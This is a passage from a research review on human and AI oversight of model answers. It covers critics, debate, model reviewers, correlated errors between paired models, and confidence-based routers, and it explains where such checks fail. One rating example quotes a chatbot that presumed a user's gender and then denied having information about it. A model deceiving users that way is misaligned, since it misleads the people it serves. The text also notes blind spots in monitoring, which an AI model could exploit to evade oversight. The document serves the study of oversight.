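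Better predictions need not lead to better answers, because a person who avoids the AI still has to answer the question. If the 60 statistics questions each have four options, someone who knows no statistics will get about 15 right by guessing. The AI gets 40 right, so this person does better to follow it, even knowing that it is unreliable here. Someone who can answer 80% of the questions will get 48 right and so benefits from the lesson, but those eight extra right answers raise accuracy across all 1,000 questions by only 0.8 percentage points. An experiment with a few dozen questions would be unlikely to detect that. At work, the lesson could help more than this suggests, because a person who recognises a risky question can often look it up or ask a colleague.

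Teaching users which kinds of problem a model tends to get wrong may also help less as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five kinds of problem, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one such kind, which covered 11.2% of its errors, so a user who remembered it would have no warning about almost nine errors in ten. Teachers could include kinds with lower error ratios, but users would then have more to remember and more of the warnings would be false.

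### When an aid helps

In most of these results, an aid helps people catch errors when it makes it easier to run a check that doesn't depend on the model's conclusion, and it does harm when it gives them another reason to agree. Selected quotations let a rater judge a sentence without seeing the AI's verdict, and a list of omissions shows the reader what to look up. Citations can help if people read them, but an unopened citation, like a verdict or a persuasive explanation, mainly gives people another reason to accept the answer.

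The rule is meant for catching errors and can be a poor guide to overall accuracy. If the AI is usually right, giving people another reason to agree with it usually helps. At the rates in the fact-checking table, showing the explanation and verdicts would produce more correct ratings than showing only the evidence if the assistant were right more than about 74% of the time. People may behave differently on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues did find that some of the other displays did better than evidence alone when the assistant was more confident. So a company that wants the highest average accuracy might reasonably choose a different display from a hospital that wants to catch rare, dangerous errors.

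Highlighting likely errors is another kind of exception, because an orange mark gives people a reason to disagree with the answer. Highlighting was useful at Accenture, where people had helped to place the marks. If the highlighter is poor, people could end up trusting the marks instead of the answer.

Showing arguments for both sides gives people reasons to agree and to disagree, but doesn't make either easier to check. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the assistant argue for both verdicts did not over-rely on it, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than with no assistant. They also had twice as much to read as any other group, and the assistant had not been trained to argue both sides. Recchia and colleagues had better results with opposing arguments when the model's own guess was wrong. They also examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right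 answer despite the model's wrong guess, and found that in 40 of them the person had drawn out contradictory statements or worked towards the answer by questioning the model in different ways.

Making checks easier also doesn't help people who never check or who already find checking easy. The practised fact-checkers no longer benefited from the evidence, perhaps because they had become good at finding it themselves. Yazan (2026) found that people continued to over-rely on a chatbot even when they could search the web. Whether they checked depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the particular answer. Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but using web search was not. People chose which sources to consult, so the difference may be due to the people rather than the sources.

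## Using a second model, and deciding which answers a person should see

An organisation can bring a second opinion into a review in two ways. It can have a model help the reviewer, who still makes the decision, for instance by criticising the answer or proposing alternatives. Or it can use a router, a program that decides for each question whether to use a model's answer or a person's. A router can save a lot of time because people see only some of the questions, but it has to send them the ones they would answer better than the model. Neither design helps much if the people and the model make the same mistakes.

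### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far those mistakes overlap. In July and August 2026, the team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions were about facts or logic, and others asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The team chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so the error rates are much higher than a user would normally see.

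For each question, they took the most common answer among three raters as a human committee's answer and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because using the committee's answer there would correct the model. The 15.5% is the risk, because the committee's answer would replace a right one. An oracle, an imaginary router that picks a right answer whenever either source has one, would score

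oracle accuracy = model accuracy + opportunity,

or 78.0%. Its lead over the better of the two sources always equals the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller. No router can do anything about the 22.0% of questions that both got wrong.

The committees were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If their errors were independent, the committees would have been right on 62.5% of these questions, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. The errors of two models overlapped more. On the questions held back for testing, the correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and the committees would score 79.1% on these test questions, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini. The committees could therefore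 be more useful than Gemini as a second opinion, even though they were slightly less accurate.

Some of the opportunity may arise because people seem to have been more willing than Sonnet to refuse tasks in general. On the more clearly specified robot tasks, people rightly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. An organisation could get part of the benefit by making the model more cautious.

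### What happened when a model helped

Shi and colleagues also gave raters two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and with no preference indicated. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| Committee accuracy, without → with help | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
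|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With help, the committees agreed much more often with the model's right answers but corrected far fewer of its wrong ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. Sonnet's help cut the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7%, which left even a perfect router less room to improve accuracy. Someone who looked only at the first column might adopt Gemini's help for the two-point gain without noticing that it made people much worse at catching Gemini's errors.

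Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. "Model wrong" refers to the answer the model gave by itself, which was not always what the raters saw. On two datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped raters. This may explain why Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions. The exact sizes of the changes are therefore uncertain, but the direction is the same for both kinds of help and matches what happened to radiologists and nurses who saw wrong advice.

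When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. This was worse than choosing at random, although seeing several answers should have made it easier to reject a bad one. In one conversation, a chatbot answered a question about the user's demographic group in a way that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the second message as deceptive. The three assisted raters saw an argument that it was deceptive and an argument that it was truthful, and two of them wrongly chose the argument that it was truthful.

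Gemini's method was meant to direct people's effort to the uncertain parts of a question. On the questions about cultural knowledge, however, 86.5% of sessions had no blanks left for the rater to fill in, so most raters were checking a completed form. When one question asked which of two replies was better, Gemini split it into smaller questions and answered the important ones in favour of the same reply. All three raters then chose that reply, while all three unassisted raters had chosen the other. (The dataset's label agrees with the unassisted raters, but it records one user's preference, so "wrong" is a strong word here.)

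*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, had a similar result. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People improved mainly by adopting the model's good suggestions rather than by catching its errors.

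Xu and colleagues found that splitting a question into smaller ones helped with reading comprehension and factual searches, but produced no correct final answers on the deception questions. GPT-5-mini had divided the conversations by topic, so its smaller questions covered subjects such as gardening advice, and none asked whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who works through a checklist written by a model should first check that the list covers the original question.

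### Critics and debate

A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer instead of proposing one. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2024 to find bugs in code. According to Shi and colleagues, it helped individual people perform better, but they did no better with it than the model did alone. More recently, programmers revised their code after about half the comments from OpenAI's automatic reviewer. That shows they found many of the comments useful, but not how many of the bugs they would have found themselves.

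Unlike a verdict, a criticism shows the reviewer where to look. If the criticism is that the 9% in the disease test applies only to healthy people, the reviewer can check that one point without solving the whole problem. But a plausible criticism of something correct can waste the reviewer's time and may lead them to introduce an error.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. In theory, each side has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the judge only has to settle the point in dispute. Experiments have given mixed results. Parrish and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* in 2022, but Michael and colleagues published *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* in 2023. Shi and colleagues conclude from this literature that debate helps mainly when the debaters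 know something the judge doesn't, for example when only they have read the source.

The newer experiments described earlier also gave conflicting results. Seeing both sides helped Recchia and colleagues' participants when the model was wrong, but it did not make Jain and colleagues' raters more accurate overall. Debate therefore looks promising for long documents that the reviewer has no time to read, and less promising for questions where the reviewer has the same evidence as both sides.

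### Models that review without a person

If people struggle to use a critic's comments, an organisation may prefer to let a model do the reviewing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as reviewers of physics solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to 79 very hard questions, and physicists and other models helped to label the first false step, if any, in each. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

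The table shows how the reviewers did when they saw only the question and the solution. A detection means flagging a solution that contains an error, wherever the error is.

| Reviewing model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 46% | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.8 |
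| Kimi K3 (little reasoning allowed) | 39% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 2.4 |

The models differed greatly. Several are small or old, and results from the top half of the table alone would be weak evidence that AI reviewers can't check reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest detection rate because it flagged nearly everything. Fable 5 was a useful reviewer, although it passed more than a quarter of the flawed solutions.

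Yeadon and colleagues then told the reviewers the correct final answer and warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. On solutions with a wrong answer, the average detection rate rose by 30 percentage points, to about 95%. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning, it fell from about 52% to 44%. The fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a similar improvement. The reviewers seem to have used the correct answer mainly to check whether each solution's final answer matched it.

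One of the 24 solutions answered a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute. It correctly said that the frequency falls, but gave a reason why the amplitude falls. Comparing final answers would never reveal this mistake. But only two of the 237 solutions reached a right answer by an argument that didn't support it. In the other 22 of the 24, the error was in a side remark or in a step that the model later repaired or abandoned, or was a miscalculation too small to affect the conclusion.

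In the final test, seven of the reviewers rechecked solutions with wrong answers after being told that those answers were known to be correct. The share they flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they had no answer to compare with. Fable 5's detection rate on these solutions fell from 83% to 19%, even though it was a strong reviewer. People who ask a model to check an answer are therefore more likely to get an independent check if they leave out their own opinion of it. Even official answers can mislead a reviewer, since Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they examined closely to be wrong or physically unsound.

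Long documents are even harder for models to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B for reviews. They mentioned 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. Both models are well behind current ones, so the useful finding is that a short instruction almost doubled the detection rate. *Critical or Compliant?* tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on reasoning with planted flaws. For all six, as for people, omissions were the hardest flaws to detect. A model reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for a person on the errors that people most need help with.

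### When two models agree

A cheap way to decide what a person should see is to ask two models and send on only their disagreements. This misses every error that both make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how many that is. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

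p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 10 of every 1,000 false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that number rises to 42.

A more accurate second model is usually a better choice than a merely different one. The usual advice is to choose models from different developers, and Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models of very different sizes, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which in the example would reduce the shared errors from 42 to 33. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate would reduce them to 29. In the actual data, mixing families made almost no difference. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted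 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%, but with a different classifier the same-family pairs did slightly better (8.4% against 8.9%).

Other work suggests that extra models add less than their number implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. If that continues, second opinions will become less independent as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between two types of automated grader that are built differently, and that passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two votes.

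Asking models about opposite claims can reveal some of the errors they share. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 but, when asked separately, also agrees that 61 is the greater number. One of these answers must be wrong, and a checker can see that without knowing which. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. For the rest, at least one model also rejected the true claim, so its answers were consistent.

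### Why confidence is a poor guide for a router

Most routers send a question to a person when the model seems unsure, or choose whichever source is more confident. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Across all the test questions combined, the best routers using unassisted committees beat Sonnet by 0.9 points, while an oracle would have beaten it by 12.

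Adjusting the confidence scores made them better calibrated but didn't solve the problem, because routing depends on discrimination, meaning higher scores for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right on 65% of questions and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. Adjusting the scores typically turns every 90% into, say, 75% and every 80% into 68%, which brings them closer to the actual accuracy but leaves the answers in the same order.

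Calibration can also look better than it is when researchers pool different kinds of work. Suppose a model is right on 90% of history questions and 40% of puzzles, and gives those figures as its confidence in each answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong puzzle answers. Shi and colleagues found that adjustment reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy to between 4 and 9 percentage points across all datasets together, but the gap within single datasets stayed at 14 to 18 points. A company whose staff do one kind of work would see a gap closer to the second range.

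Even a router that could identify exactly when the model was likely to be wrong would need to predict whether a person would do better. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of the 122 test questions where it was least confident, and unassisted people were right on 28.4%. These questions were hard for people too, so sending them all to people would have lowered accuracy on them by nine points. In the full test of 952 questions, the best router scored 69.3% and the model alone 68.9%, a difference of about four questions. Xu and colleagues say their study was far too small to detect an effect of this size. The opportunity was 8.9%, so the router captured very little of it.

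A router can also miss errors that a model repeats. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases where the committee was right. One router measured confidence by how often Sonnet's answers agreed, so it kept the wrong answer in all 39 cases.

A router could instead use what is known about a particular task. In the cultural questions, raters and models marked each of several answers true or false, and in 93% of questions exactly one was true. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, the committee alone got the question right in 96 cases and Sonnet alone in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, Sonnet alone was right in 133 cases and the committee alone in 20. Following the committee only when Sonnet marked more than one answer as true would have raised Sonnet's accuracy by about six points. But Shi and colleagues found this pattern after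 seeing the answers, and it depends on how the test was written. When they gave a language model routing rules based on the patterns in Xu and colleagues' study, it did no better than using AI for everything. Each organisation probably has to learn such rules from its own records.

### When to automate, assist or defer

Routing did work in a simpler setting. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied people deciding whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates on statements of the same kind.

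Let x be the AI's estimate and V(x) the share of statements people judge correctly when they see it. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is therefore to automate a statement when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise to give it to a person. At x = 50% the AI might as well toss a coin, while people were right 62% of the time. At 81% people were right 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by simply following the AI. The lines crossed at 33% and 69%, and the best policy was to give people only the statements between those limits.

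In September 2024 the researchers tested this with new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, counting zero for automated ones.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
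| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last two designs were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, and took less than half the time of having people judge everything. Once the router had removed the easy statements, showing people the AI's estimate added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. An estimate near 50% gives a person very little information. When people judged every statement, showing them the estimate raised accuracy by 3.5 points, so it is clearly worthwhile where rules or customs require a person to make every decision.

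People did worse than the AI on its confident statements mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In most chatbot experiments, people instead rely too much on the AI, perhaps because they see a fluent argument, whereas these participants saw only a percentage.

The task probably suited routing better than Shi and colleagues' questions did. All the statements were of one kind, and the researchers had tens of thousands of labelled examples for calibrating the AI. There were also only two possible answers, which makes a completely unsure AI easy to beat.

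Agarwal and colleagues used their estimate of V to predict how people would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, when it can search the web. Sol was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The prediction assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as the study's participants did to GPT-4o's. Those participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on each statement, and specialists might improve accuracy more.

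People would check 139 of every 1,000 statements, which would yield about four more right verdicts than using Sol alone. At 45 seconds per check, that is roughly 26 minutes for each extra right verdict. About 133 verdicts would still be wrong by the dataset's labels, but some of the labels may be at fault. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels. More than half of the 133 would be on statements where Sol was confident, so the router would never show them to anyone. To find those errors, someone would have to check a random sample of the answers the router had approved.
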